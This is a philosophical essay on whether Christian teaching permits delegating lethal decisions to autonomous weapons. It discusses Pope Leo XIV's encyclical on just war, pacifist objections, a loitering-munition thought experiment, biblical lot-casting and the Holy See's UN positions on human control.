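War was the other large part of the commission, and Leo XIV (2026) appeared to withdraw some or all of that too in *Magnifica Humanitas*. In section 192 he wrote that just war theory, "all too often" used to justify any kind of war, "is now outdated", though he said this "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". His footnote quotes Francis's complaint that people had claimed a justification for every war in recent decades and had stretched the right of defence to cover "preventive" attacks. The encyclical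 came out in May, three months after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, had used just war theory to defend that war.

Theologians and journalists disagree about how much of just war teaching Leo gave up. The Straits Times' *Spurning just war, Pope Leo ends Catholic 'permission slip' for conflicts* reported that he had "repudiated" a teaching the Church had used since at least the fifth century. Aleteia (2026), a Catholic news site, thought his judgement carried special weight because he belongs to the Augustinian order and was setting aside Augustine's framework. The Catholic peace movement welcomed the sentence, and Pax Christi USA (2026) thought it had moved a decades-old Catholic debate. Cardinal McElroy (2026), in *With Pope Leo leading, peace teaching is eclipsing just war tradition*, described a more gradual change, in which peacebuilding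 and nonviolence move to the centre of Catholic teaching.

Other scholars think Leo kept the theory's principles and rejected its abuse. Winright (2026), in *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?*, argues that Leo's words about self-defence preserve the Catechism's conditions for legitimate defence, which the Catechism itself identifies with just war doctrine. The Dialog, a Catholic newspaper, summarises these conditions: the aggressor must be doing lasting, grave and certain damage, all other means of stopping it must have failed, the defence must have serious prospects of success, and the weapons must not cause worse evils than they remove. Winright also notes, following the philosopher Gregory Reichberg, that Leo uses the theory's criteria, including last resort and the protection of civilians, when he discusses AI weapons. Feser, the defender of capital punishment, reads the sentence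 the same way. Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* quotes him as saying that what Leo considers outdated is any use of the principles to permit war for purposes other than strict defence.

A third group accepted that Leo had rejected the theory and thought he was wrong. Lawler (2026), in *No, the just-war tradition is not 'outdated'*, was "dismayed", although he acknowledged that Pius XII had used similar language in 1948. But Pius called out of date only the narrower theory that war is an apt and proportionate way to settle international conflicts. Word on Fire's *'Magnifica Humanitas' and the Just War Theory* asked which ethical guidelines are supposed to govern war if the old ones have lapsed.

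The wording supports Winright and Feser. If people may still fight in self-defence, someone has to decide what counts as an attack, who may order the response and how much force is too much. Just war theory was meant to answer those questions. Before the encyclical, Leo also told a reporter that self-defence has always been allowed, according to Catholic World Report's *Pope Leo XIV says violence is a last resort*. But he seems to want more than stricter enforcement of the old rules. In June he told journalists that the theory came from centuries when nobody could imagine modern weapons, and he made "overcoming" it a theme for a meeting of cardinals that month, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported. In November, The Week's *Is the Catholic Church's just-war theory obsolete?* described the Church as still reviewing the doctrine.

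Even if Feser is right, the Church has given up something Aquinas thought essential. Aquinas held that a war is just when the enemy deserves it because of some fault, and he quoted Augustine's definition of just wars as wars that avenge injuries. A war to punish a guilty nation does not count as self-defence in the strictest sense. Since the Church now rejects execution as well, it no longer lets anyone kill as a punishment, only to stop an attack. This brings the soldier closer to Aquinas's private defender. The Catechism still leaves the decision to those responsible for the common good, so the requirement of public office remains, but they now have to judge whether there is any other way to stop the enemy rather than whether he deserves to die.

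### Christians who reject the commission

Christian pacifists hold that God never gave Christians permission to kill. They cite Jesus's instruction not to resist an evildoer (Matthew 5:39) and his order to Peter to put away his sword (Matthew 26:52). Around the year 200, the North African writer Tertullian concluded that when Jesus disarmed Peter, he disarmed every soldier. An opinion piece in The Irish Times (2026) claims that Christians generally held to nonviolence for three centuries and refused to join the legions, and it describes section 192 as a welcome return to that teaching. But Tertullian himself mentions Christians serving in the army.

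Pacifists have to explain the wars that God commands in the Old Testament. According to *De Laicis*, by the Catholic theologian Bellarmine, the Dutch humanist Erasmus answered that God tolerated war among the ancient Israelites but that Christ and the apostles forbade it to Christians. Bellarmine considered this a heresy, so his account is not impartial, but it is clear. He attributes the same teaching to the Anabaptists, radical Protestants who baptised only adults.

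Christian pacifists also have to explain Romans 13:4, where Paul calls the ruler God's servant for his readers' good. They have done so in two ways. In the Schleitheim Confession of 1527, Anabaptists accepted that God had ordained the sword to punish the wicked, but "outside the perfection of Christ". A ruler might hold the commission, but no Christian could serve as a magistrate. The Mennonite theologian John Howard Yoder went further in *The Politics of Jesus* (1972). He argued that God puts rulers in order as a librarian puts books in order, without having written them or approving of what they contain. On his reading, Paul describes what God permits and does not authorise anyone to kill. Critics can object that "God's servant" sounds like more than toleration. Pacifists can reply that in Isaiah 10 God calls the Assyrian empire the rod of his anger and then punishes it for what it did.

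Aquinas answered the pacifists' texts. He thought Jesus's words to Peter about the sword condemned people who take it up on their own authority. On the command not to resist evil, he agreed with Augustine that Christians must always be ready not to resist, but must sometimes resist for the common good, or even for the good of the enemy. He also repeated Augustine's point that John the Baptist told soldiers to be content with their pay and did not tell them to leave the army (Luke 3:14). This is weak evidence for a commission, because John spoke before Jesus had begun to teach.

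Aquinas did require nonviolence of the clergy, because they serve at the altar and represent Christ, who did not strike back when people struck him. He cites 1 Peter 2:23, but that passage tells household servants to follow Christ's example, so a pacifist can fairly ask why the example should bind only the clergy.

Not everyone who opposes war goes this far. Winright borrows the historian David Cortright's distinction between absolute pacifists, who reject all war, and people who oppose war in principle but accept some force to defend themselves or protect the vulnerable. He places Leo and the present Catholic Church in the second group. For them, it still matters under what conditions a commander may kill. An absolute pacifist will also object to the searching drone, but she doesn't need to ask whether the commander may leave the decision to it, because she thinks he had no right to make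 that decision himself.

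## Does handing a lethal decision to a machine exceed the authority God gave?

Unlike absolute pacifists, Christians who believe that God commissions some people to kill need a reason to object to the machine in particular. For them the authority argument has to show that a commander who could rightly have shot a man herself, or sent a soldier to shoot him, does wrong when she sends a machine. Written out in full, it runs:

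1. The authority to take human life belongs to God.
2. Human beings may exercise it only under a commission from him, so whoever makes a lethal decision must hold that commission.
3. Only someone who can judge the case and answer for the death may hold the commission.
4. A machine can do neither.
5. When an autonomous weapon kills someone, the machine has made the lethal decision.

If all five premises are true, the commander who launched the weapon has caused a death that God did not authorise.

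### Who argues this way

Religious writers usually assert two or three of these premises and leave the others unstated. Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit in training who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, comes close to stating the whole argument in *The machines must not choose who dies*. He writes that the Church has long insisted that "no one rightfully possesses the authority" to end a human life, and that nobody may therefore delegate killing to an algorithm. Taken literally, this would also forbid soldiers to kill. But Owuamanam wants human control over weapons, not an end to all armed force, so he needs something like the second premise, that some people may kill on God's terms.

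Two American Protestants argue from Bible passages that they read as giving humans the authority to kill. Andrew Walker, a Southern Baptist ethicist, cites God's words to Noah, "by man shall his blood be shed", in National Review's *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War* (2026). He takes them to mean that humans must carry out any justified killing, and he concludes that AI may assist a soldier but never authorise the shot. *Who Bears the Sword*, an essay that the blogging pastor pastormiles drafted with AI tools, relies on Paul's remark that the ruler does not carry the sword for nothing. He writes that God made humans morally responsible for the sword and will ask how they used it.

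Pope Leo XIV defends the third and fourth premises but does not derive them from the first two. In a passage of his encyclical quoted by the USCCB, he writes that moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person, so it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) also quotes him asking for human control that is "effective, self-aware and responsible". These reasons come from the agency argument. In The Catholic University of America's *Autonomous Weapons vs. Moral Agents*, the theologian Charles Camosy lists both the need for moral agency in lethal decisions and the strict limits on a state's power to kill, but he doesn't say how one bears on the other.

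The numbered argument is therefore partly a reconstruction. Augustine and Aquinas supply the first two premises, and modern writers on AI supply the last two. Nobody quite spells out the step that judging the case and answering for it are conditions of God's commission, not just moral duties of anyone who kills. Aquinas suggests this when he requires a judgement before an execution and tells the executioner to refuse a plainly unjust sentence, but he was writing about human courts and executioners.

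### One munition, ten square kilometres, two hours

Suppose a commander's battalion is defending a town, and her scouts report enemy fighters slipping through the farmland to the north. She launches a munition that can search for two hours, limits it to an area of ten square kilometres and selects a target profile of an adult on foot with a long weapon. Seventy minutes later, the camera picks out a man at the edge of an orchard, the software scores him as a match, and the munition dives and kills him. The commander is in a meeting about fuel by then, and neither she nor anyone else has seen his picture.

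If we assume that he really was an enemy fighter and that a soldier who shot him would have done nothing wrong, we can set aside the danger of mistakes and consider only the question of authority.

Someone who agrees with Hume that God has reserved no special authority over life will reject the first premise, and a pacifist will reject the second. Other believers can accept both. The commander serves a government that is defending its people, so she holds a commission even on the narrow terms that recent popes still allow. She can also judge and answer for her judgement, as the third premise requires. But she used that judgement on the farmland, the two hours and the profile. She could fully explain to God why she sent a munition there that afternoon, but if he asked why this man died, she could say only that the man matched the profile.

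The munition cannot make even that claim, so the fourth premise seems to hold for now. The rest of the argument depends on who made the lethal decision. The Red Cross and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots both argue that the operator of such a weapon does not determine its specific targets. The commander might object that she made the decision when she decided that every armed adult in that farmland should die.

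### The munition as an instrument

Clint Hinote, a Christian and a retired three-star general in the US Air Force, would take the commander's side. In WORLD's *Killer robots*, he says that God gives free will to people and people can't give it to machines, so a weapon that seems to decide is only acting within limits people set. "We have set the rule base up," he says, and people remain responsible for what the machines do. He counts the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that guides itself after launch, as an autonomous weapon that has been in service since the 1990s.

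The missile is a poor precedent because a fire-and-forget missile normally acts alone only after a human has chosen the target, and The Gospel Coalition's *Why Christians Should Lead the Ban on Killer Robots* draws the line there. Hinote's principle is harder to dismiss, because armies have always spread the work of killing over many people. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) describes a chain of 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war down to the attack, with no single moral decision-maker. A person in the chain can decide to delegate. So it isn't enough to object that the commander made only part of the decision, since that is true of every officer.

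*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", instructions that a commander gives beforehand so that she stays morally and legally responsible for what the weapon later does. But a commander who goes along with a machine through automation bias has abdicated her duty as a moral agent, so signing a directive without thinking does not fulfil that duty.

The best answer to Hinote is that setting a rule is not the same as applying it to a particular person. If a parliament makes murder a capital crime, a court must still find that a man is a murderer before anyone may hang him. The commander has, in effect, passed a law covering ten square kilometres for two hours, and the man in the orchard died under it without a hearing. Soldiers don't hold hearings either, and an infantryman who sees an enemy uniform usually fires, but he has at least looked at the man he is shooting.

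The answer also has limits, because the fifth premise is true of only some uses of the munition. If the commander had watched three men carry a mortar into a barn and sent the munition there within the minute, she would have left it almost nothing to decide.

### A barrage, a landmine and a patrol

Suppose the same commander orders an artillery barrage on a wood where she believes an enemy company is sheltering. The shells kill eleven men, none of whom she has identified. If a killing falls outside the commission whenever the commander hasn't identified her victim, then these killings do, and so do most deaths in modern war.

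Some Christians come close to accepting that. *Delegating Death*, by the Anglican essayist cadoyle, traces the loss of moral agency in killing back to the American Civil War, when gunners began to fire at positions too far away for them to see a face. Those who accept artillery must find some other difference between the wood and the farmland. One difference is time. The commander judged the wood as it was that morning, and the shells landed before much could change, while the man in the orchard may have been asleep in a village when she launched the munition. Another is that she judged the people in the wood to be an enemy company, and if they were loggers the mistake is hers. She made no such judgement about the people in the farmland, and left the munition to identify them and act on the result.

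This affects the argument of a brief that fourteen Catholic scholars filed in an American appeals court in support of Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to let the US Department of War use its models in lethal autonomous weapons. The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) argue that every violent act in a just war needs "a particular judgment by a human" about whether the force is proportionate, and another about sparing noncombatants. They conclude that autonomous weapons fail this test by definition. A barrage can pass because the commander judged that attack, but the munition can pass too if the violent act is the launch. Their conclusion follows only if the strike in the orchard was a separate act that needed its own judgement. The seventy minutes between the launch and the strike are a good reason to think it was, but that reason disappears in the case of the mortar in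 the barn.

The munition most closely resembles a landmine, though a landmine has no camera or software. Engineers set the rule for when a mine detonates by choosing the pressure that triggers it, and someone steps on it months or years later. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, has said that there is no moral high ground in a mine that can't tell a school bus from Russian armour. Pastormiles quotes him with approval, then points out that most of the world responded to such mines by banning them.

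Luckey's remark raises a problem for the fifth premise. If letting a machine decide were what made a mine wrong, a mine that could recognise a school bus would be worse than one that couldn't, because it would decide more. Hardly anybody believes this. A defender of the authority argument would do better to claim that both mines are wrong for the same reason, that each kills people nobody has judged, and that the cruder mine is also indiscriminate. She must then condemn even a minefield that kills only enemy soldiers, whereas many people oppose mines on grounds that don't require this.

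Suppose the commander sends eight soldiers to search the same farmland for the same two hours, with the same description of the enemy, and one of them shoots the man in the orchard. She knows no more about him than she did before. Yet traditional Christian ethics does not object to the order, so it evidently lets a commander leave the lethal decision to somebody else. The soldier shares her commission, and he can hold his fire if the man turns out to be a farmer with a hoe. Even on Augustine's comparison of such a soldier to a sword, he is guilty if he obeys a plainly wicked command. The soldier and the commander are both responsible. Cadoyle makes a similar point, that one person does not give up moral responsibility when another takes it on.

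The patrol shows that delegation itself can't be the problem. The difference must be something the soldier can do and the munition can't.

### Could a machine ever judge?

According to the Gospel Coalition article, God created people with a working moral sense, and humans will never be able to build an algorithm that tells an enemy from an innocent person. The second claim is partly a forecast about engineering, and engineers may prove it wrong. The fourteen Catholic scholars are more careful, noting that Anthropic objected only because present systems are not reliable enough, whereas they object on principle. Weighing proportionality takes prudence, the virtue in Catholic ethics of seeing what is right in a particular case, and they deny that pattern matching could ever amount to prudence.

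Anyone defending a principle of this kind has to explain what a prudent person has that a very good pattern-matcher would lack. If the difference is that she reaches better verdicts, a future machine might reach them too. If the difference is that she understands what she is doing and others can rightly blame her for it, the principle is about accountability rather than good judgment.

The objection is on firmer ground when it rests on accountability, which better sensors would not give a machine. *‘Target’ or Man?*, in New Oxford Review, says "only persons can" bear responsibility, because they have consciences and stand before God. In The Washington Stand, an evangelical site, an article on Leo's encyclical says that accountability before God is personal and nobody can transfer it to code.

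But this defence of the fourth premise helps the commander. If her accountability cannot move to the munition, she still answers to God for the man in the orchard. The Gospel Coalition article also quotes a statement in which Southern Baptists deny that people *can* delegate human agency or moral culpability in war to AI. Hinote could agree with that statement. If such delegation is impossible, no one can be guilty of it. A person can also answer for a harm without having decided on it, as an owner does when her dog bites someone while she is out of the room. The authority argument therefore needs the same further premise as the agency argument, that whoever answers for a death must also have judged the case.

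### Tool or agent

Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Vatican's diplomat at the UN in Geneva, distinguishes choices from decisions. An article at Word on Fire explains that a machine makes a choice when it selects among options by set criteria, while a decision is a human act that takes account of ethics and the dignity of the people it affects. The Catholic Herald (2025) quotes Balestrero as saying that no machine should ever make the decision to take a human life. If his distinction is right, no machine can make that decision, and the fifth premise is false as it stands, because the munition made a choice and not a lethal decision. The more firmly a believer holds that machines can't judge, the harder it is for her to defend that premise.

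In his post *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, the philosopher Robillard (2017) answered secular critics who worry about a responsibility gap, a death for which nobody can fairly be blamed. He argued that an autonomous weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or it isn't. If it isn't, the people who designed and launched it are responsible for any harm they knew of or should have known of, and any other harm is an accident, like any other misfire. If it is an agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy. It may then also have rights, and the people who switch it off or make it fight their wars may be wronging it. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), the journal article behind the post, he calls it incoherent to imagine a weapon that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them.

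Robillard's dilemma applies easily here, though he did not write about God. A machine that is a mere tool cannot usurp God's authority, any more than a falling tower can. If the machine is a true agent, it could usurp that authority, but God could also commission it. If God could make Nero's officials his servants, it is hard to see why he couldn't do the same with a just machine. Either way, a machine's involvement alone does not make the killing in the orchard wrong.

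The argument can avoid this problem by dropping the claim that the machine has taken anything. When a coin toss settles which team bats first, the coin is not an agent, but neither captain chose the result. A tool can settle a question without the tool or anyone else deciding it. The munition needs only what one writer at E-International Relations calls "operational autonomy", the ability to do a task without an operator's help. The fifth premise can then be weakened to the claim that when an autonomous weapon kills someone, nobody who holds the commission has decided that this person should die. Owuamanam describes the wrong in nearly these terms. He writes that a human may authorise the weapon's deployment, but at the moment of death no one "holds that death in conscience and chooses it". Cadoyle concludes that "No one has killed" after listing the scientist, the contractor, the official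 and the commander, each of whom performs a technical function.

Cadoyle goes too far there, and the same essay elsewhere holds a commander answerable for the deaths that result from her orders. The commander did kill the man in the orchard, but nobody judged that he should die. Similarly, a governor who alone may sign death warrants might sign twenty blank ones and have a machine fill in the names of prisoners whose files fit a description he wrote. His signatures would be genuine and nobody would have stolen his power, but the prisoners would die without the decision that the law required him to make.

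In this version of the objection, the commander is guilty of giving up authority she had rather than exceeding it. The theologian Reed writes that people may be tempted to "abrogate" responsibility to the machine, meaning to evade it. A writer in The Living Church, an Anglican magazine, adds that the calling to act responsibly belongs to people as bearers of God's image, so handing it to something nonhuman denies their own humanity.

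Robillard would probably say that this adds nothing to ordinary negligence, and that we should ask what the commander knew and what she ought to have checked. But a careful commander whose munitions kill only enemy fighters is not negligent. The religious critic thinks she has still done wrong, because she took a man's life without deciding to kill him. Robillard's dilemma does not settle this disagreement.

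### Does any text forbid passing the commission on?

No verse in the Bible forbids a ruler to leave a lethal decision to a device. The Genesis verse Walker cites comes closest, but it is weak support for a ban. Some translators read the Hebrew as "for that man", meaning in return for the victim's life, rather than "by man". Even on the usual reading, blood shed by a munition that a man sends is still shed by man. In the verse before, God also demands a reckoning from animals that kill people, so the passage does not seem to depend on who can exercise moral judgement.

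Other passages concern who may receive the power to judge. In Exodus 18, Moses is wearing himself out by hearing every dispute in Israel. His father-in-law tells him to appoint other judges, but only capable men who fear God, are trustworthy and hate bribes. In Deuteronomy 17, a court may put someone to death only on the word of two or three witnesses, who must face the condemned person and throw the first stones. This fits the idea that the same person should both judge and answer for the judgment. But both passages give rules for courts, not for war.

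An outright ban exists in Roman law. The Digest, a sixth-century compilation that appears in English in *The Civil Law*, includes the rule that a person who has received the right to sentence offenders to death cannot transfer it to another. Roman jurists also held that someone who exercises delegated jurisdiction may not delegate it again. If rulers hold the sword as God's delegates, the fit is very neat. The jurists, though, were thinking of provincial governors and their deputies, and nobody is bound to suppose that God follows Roman administrative practice. The ban is also too strict to help, because it rules out human deputies. Extended to the battlefield, it would forbid the patrol along with the munition. (Jewish law has a separate rule about whether anyone can appoint an agent to commit a wrong.)

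The nature of the commission supports the third premise better than any single text does. If God's authority over life is like an owner's, he might permit killing without caring much about the means, just as a landowner who lets a neighbour cull ten deer may not mind whether she uses a rifle or a trap. If his authority is like a court's, he hands over a power to judge, and a person who brings about a death without judging has failed to exercise that power rather than exercised it badly. The third premise follows quite naturally from this second reading but hardly at all from the first, which is the one believers rely on when they object to autonomous weapons on the ground that God owns life.

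Camosy is not sure that a swarm of drones choosing who lives and who dies is "war" in the Catholic sense, because war in that sense is a thoroughly human enterprise. If it isn't war, a commission to wage war doesn't cover it. But then the old rules of war might not cover it either, and people would presumably want those rules to restrain the killing in the orchard, whatever they call it.

### Casting lots

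People in the Bible sometimes leave a grave choice to a process that involves no judgment, and believe that God decides through it. According to Proverbs 16:33, people cast the lot, but every decision comes from the Lord. In Jonah 1:7, sailors caught in a storm cast lots to learn who is to blame for it, and the lot falls on Jonah. A defender of the munition might argue that God can direct software as easily as a lot, so a commander who leaves the decision about the man in the orchard to the software has left it to God.

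The sailors' next actions spoil the comparison. They ask Jonah who he is and what he has done. He admits he is running away from God and tells them to throw him into the sea. They try to row ashore instead. Only when that fails do they throw him in, after begging God not to hold them guilty of innocent blood. In Joshua 7, a selection, probably by lot, identifies Achan as a thief. Joshua asks him to confess and sends men to search his tent before the people stone him. In 1 Samuel 14, the lot falls on King Saul's son Jonathan, who has broken an oath he had not heard about. Saul means to kill him, but the army prevents it.

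In each story, somebody questions, checks or overrules before anyone dies. A program that flagged the man in the orchard and left a person to investigate him would resemble those lots, but the munition is more like a lot that kills the person it falls on.

The sailors could also take the lot as God's answer because none of them could influence it. The munition's result depends on the profile that the commander selected and the images that engineers used to train the software, so calling it God's choice would hide the choices these people made. Proverbs 16:33 covers every outcome, but if that were enough to authorise a killing, the verse would also authorise a murderer's bullet. Hume met the same difficulty when he appealed to providence. In the book of Esther, the Persian minister Haman casts lots to pick the day for massacring the Jews, and no reader takes the result for God's permission.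 Aquinas thought that people who cast lots without need were tempting God.

The Bible's accounts of casting lots show that the third premise must stay narrow. People cast lots to divide the land among the tribes of Israel and to choose an apostle to replace Judas, and nobody objects. A believer therefore has to hold that a killing needs a human judgement between the selection and the death, because a ban on leaving any serious matter to a process would also rule out these uses of lots.

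### How much the argument borrows

Without the third premise, the authority argument does not count against the commander. Life still belongs to God, she still holds a commission, and the munition is another thing she may use. Hinote accepts all of this, and Jason Thacker, a Southern Baptist writer, seems to as well. In Christianity Today's *Rumors of AI Wars* (2018), Thacker asked whether people should "pass authority onto these machines". He insisted that humans must keep the responsibility God gave them, but he also called AI a God-given tool and wanted his country to keep developing it for defence.

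The third premise is largely a religious version of the agency argument. It requires judgement and answerability, and Leo and the fourteen scholars defend that requirement mostly with reasons an atheist could accept. The premise also has religious support of its own. The idea of God as judge and the witnesses in Deuteronomy show why killing without judgement might abuse a divine commission. But they don't show what counts as judgement, or whether the commander's thinking before the launch was enough. The case against the munition depends on the answers to those questions, which belong to the agency argument.

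The first two premises still add something, because if judging the case is a term of God's commission, no parliament or army can waive it. People might agree to relax a duty they owed only to one another. For example, two armies could consent to fight with autonomous weapons, or a parliament could vote that the danger was grave enough to allow them.

They might also exclude a future machine that satisfied the third premise, since it would still need a commission, and it is unclear whether it could get one. Rulers have always enrolled soldiers without God approving each one, and a ruler might claim to enrol the machine in the same way. To refute that claim, a believer would have to show that God gave the authority to kill only to human beings, and the best text for that is Walker's doubtful "by man".

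## What do the Christian churches object to, and on what grounds?

Church leaders who condemn autonomous weapons mostly argue that a machine lacks the conscience and judgement a lethal decision needs (the agency argument), and seldom use the authority argument. Most of the official documents come from the Holy See, the pope's central government, which signs treaties as a state does and belongs to the weapons convention that meets in Geneva. Protestant and Orthodox churches have published less. Some Christians accept the weapons, though they agree with the pope on more than one might expect.

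### The Holy See's case before the encyclical

The Holy See's diplomats have opposed autonomous weapons at the UN since at least 2013. In 2016 they gave the experts in Geneva a working paper, *Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. In 2021 they submitted another, on how to translate ethical concerns into rules, and proposed an international organisation for AI. Their central claim, that a weapons system can "never be a morally responsible subject", has hardly changed. The Catholic bishops of England and Wales quote and endorse it in *The Church's call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*.

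The claim that an autonomous weapon is not a morally responsible subject does not rule the weapon out by itself. A rifle is not a morally responsible subject either, and the Church lets soldiers carry rifles. The Holy See also has to show that some part of killing must be done by a responsible subject, and that an autonomous weapon takes over that part.

In an address to G7 leaders in June 2024, Pope Francis drew the same distinction as Archbishop Balestrero between a machine's choice and a human decision, adding that deciding takes a practical evaluation that people make in their hearts. He asked governments to ban lethal autonomous weapons because "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". Balestrero repeated that sentence at a UN meeting in August, according to Catholic News Agency's *Vatican again calls for a moratorium on killer robots* (2024). He also complained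 that armies were using battlefields as "testing grounds" for such weapons, Vatican News (2024) reported.

Pope Francis objects to a machine's choice replacing a human decision. This wording is more careful than the common slogan that machines must not decide who dies.

In January 2025 the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI. They too objected that autonomous weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgement, and added that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely to machines that destroy on a large scale. Aleteia's *AI weapons should never be used in war, says Vatican* (2026) reprints their quotation from Francis, who thought that remote control had made people more "cold and detached" about war and less aware of their responsibility. That complaint applies to far more than autonomous weapons, since the pilot of a remote-controlled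 drone may approve every strike and still feel detached.

In his first message for the World Day of Peace, published in December 2025, Leo XIV wrote that political and military leaders increasingly tend to "shirk responsibility" as they delegate decisions about life and death to machines. News Ghana's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Against Delegating Military Decisions to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that he called this a betrayal of the principles of humanism that safeguard every civilisation. Two months later, a Vatican official, Monsignor Daniel Pacho, told the UN's Conference on Disarmament that when autonomous weapons become the combatants, moral judgement "disappears, as does the burden of responsibility" (Crux, *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons-development*, 2026).

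Leo's verb is better than Pacho's, because a general who blames the software is still responsible for the deaths. If responsibility disappeared, the Holy See would have nobody to accuse.

### Why moral judgement is not calculation

Leo XIV gave the Church's fullest reasoning in sections 197 to 200 of his encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. In section 198 he responds to people who speak of "artificial moral agents", as if machines could tell right from wrong more consistently than human beings. He argues that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation", because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person. He does not deny that a machine might be more consistent.

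Leo does not define these terms in the passage, but the case of the man in the orchard shows roughly what they add to calculation. The munition calculates when it turns a camera image into a score and compares it with a threshold. A soldier with a conscience can ask whether it would be wrong to shoot this man even though he fits her orders. She takes personal responsibility if she treats the shot as her own act, for which others may hold her to account. She recognises him as a person if she sees somebody with a life of his own, not just a match for a description.

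Leo concludes from this that nobody may entrust a lethal decision to an artificial system. He assumes without saying so that such a decision requires moral judgement, and not merely the answer a good judge would have given. That assumption needs a defence, because people sensibly trust a calculator's sums even though it does not understand arithmetic. If software spared the right people more often than frightened nineteen-year-old soldiers do, a critic could ask what harm its lack of a conscience had done.

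Leo's best reply is that responsibility and recognition matter in themselves, not just as aids to accuracy. Similarly, if a program sent an injured man the right words at the right moment, he would still not have had an apology from the person who hurt him. On this view, the soldier owes the man in the orchard her own judgement, and a correct score from the munition is no substitute. This makes Leo's version of the agency argument deontological, so tests of accuracy cannot refute it. They can only make it harder to defend, if they show that keeping soldiers in charge leads to more deaths.

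In the same section Leo writes that "no algorithm can make war morally acceptable." This applies even to software that only advises, since an unjust attack stays unjust when a person has approved each target on a screen. He still asks engineers to instil values and sound judgement in AI systems as far as they can, so that the systems help people to hear their own consciences. In section 183 he also grants that AI "can enhance the defense and protection of civilians", then lists its dangers, including that it may make force easier to use and shield people from responsibility. So he does not object in principle to a program that warns a gunner that the building in her sights is a school, as long as the gunner still judges what to do.

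### Three criteria and three requirements

Leo thinks general appeals to ethics are not enough, so in section 199 he sets out three criteria for judging military technology. The first is personal responsibility, which means others must be able to identify and check the chain of people who design, train, authorise and use a system. The second is time, which means speed and efficiency must never be the main motive for an irreversible decision. The third is civilian protection, which means combatants must not be confused with noncombatants. On this third point, Leo adds that any technology that makes it easier to attack "without seeing the face of human beings" lowers the moral threshold of conflict.

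In section 200 he draws three requirements from these criteria and calls them non-negotiable:

- People must be able to reconstruct how a system reached its result, so that nobody can put the blame on "the machine".
- Nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". It must stay under human control that is effective, self-aware and responsible.
- States must agree on a shared framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians and the infrastructure they need to survive.

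The commander's munition could meet several of these criteria. Engineers can make it log every image and score, and her army can keep a list of everyone who built, approved and launched it. Nobody rushed her decision, so the criterion of time seems to apply more to an approval system in which an operator has eight seconds for each target and agrees out of habit. The munition may also be good at telling a rifle from a hoe. Its operator doesn't see the man's face, but neither does an artillery crew, and Leo says that such technology lowers the threshold without saying that nobody may ever use it.

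Using the munition does seem to break the rule against delegating the decision. Better explanations of how the software works would not help, because Leo wrote "opaque *or* automated", and a completely transparent program that chose the man in the orchard would still be automated. The commander's only defence is that she delegated nothing, because she had already made the decision when she launched the munition.

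Leo forbids this delegation, but in these four sections he does not ask for a treaty banning the weapons. In section 197 he asks for "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on AI in war. Leo XIV (2026) used a stronger word when he presented the encyclical on 25 May, and said AI had to be "disarmed", meaning freed from the ways of thinking that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death. He compared AI to nuclear energy, which he said must also serve everyone, so he evidently did not mean getting rid of it.

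### What the pope asked for in October and November

Speaking on 30 October 2026 to scientists and others attending a conference organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life, Leo encouraged the states about to meet in Geneva "to take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons" (English text quoted in Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). He also said that people can never delegate certain decisions, because a person put on a list of targets or into a border-control database may become a mere set of data (TVN24, *Papież apeluje o "rozbrojenie" sztucznej inteligencji*).

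Humans can draw up a list of targets and fire at the people on it. The danger of treating people as data therefore arises before any autonomous weapon is launched, and may arise without one.

Leo also rejected proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood. "Machines are tools, not persons," he said, and he feared that people who suffered harm would have to confront "a faceless entity". Leo takes the tool side of Robillard's dilemma over whether such a weapon is a tool or an agent. He seems to worry that an army would call its weapon an agent so that it could blame the weapon instead of itself.

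In Silverman's English translation, decisions about the use of force must remain subject to human "oversight", while the Spanish in Europa Press' *El Papa León XIV pide a los Estados "pasos concretos"* has human *control*. The difference could matter, because a person who has only a few seconds to veto a strike arguably oversees the weapon but probably doesn't control it.

The Holy See chose the term "control" in November. Several news sites correctly reported that it submitted a working paper to the review conference in Geneva. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the paper's four parts and links to the text on the Holy See's Geneva mission website. Payne's *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference* gives the paper's date as 19 November. The paper repeats Leo's reasoning about calculation almost word for word and adds practical detail and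 a legal argument.

In its legal argument, the Holy See treats obeying the laws of war as necessary but not sufficient. According to the summary in RIIAL's *Santa Sede*, it holds that even if an autonomous weapon killed only enemy fighters and never used more force than the law allows, the prior question of whether anyone may delegate lethal force at all would remain open. It appeals to the Martens clause, first written into the laws of war in 1899, which says that where no specific rule applies, people are still protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The Holy See's mission had likewise argued, in an earlier statement reported by Catholic Review, that morality, experience and "soldierly virtues" may forbid conduct that no law expressly prohibits.

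This comes closer to the authority argument than anything else the Holy See has told the UN, because it concerns whether commanders have the right to delegate rather than how well the weapon performs. But the diplomats appeal to the public's conscience rather than God's authority. A government could reply that publics disagree, or that the clause fills gaps in the law but does not create bans.

The Holy See wants human control to give operators a real opportunity to question a recommendation and refuse to use force. It does not accept nominal supervision when events move too fast for anyone to intervene. Control must also keep working when communications deteriorate. A veto system would not meet this requirement, because it attacks unless it receives an order to stop. The paper also warns that opposing sides' algorithms could interact in unforeseen ways and escalate a conflict beyond control.

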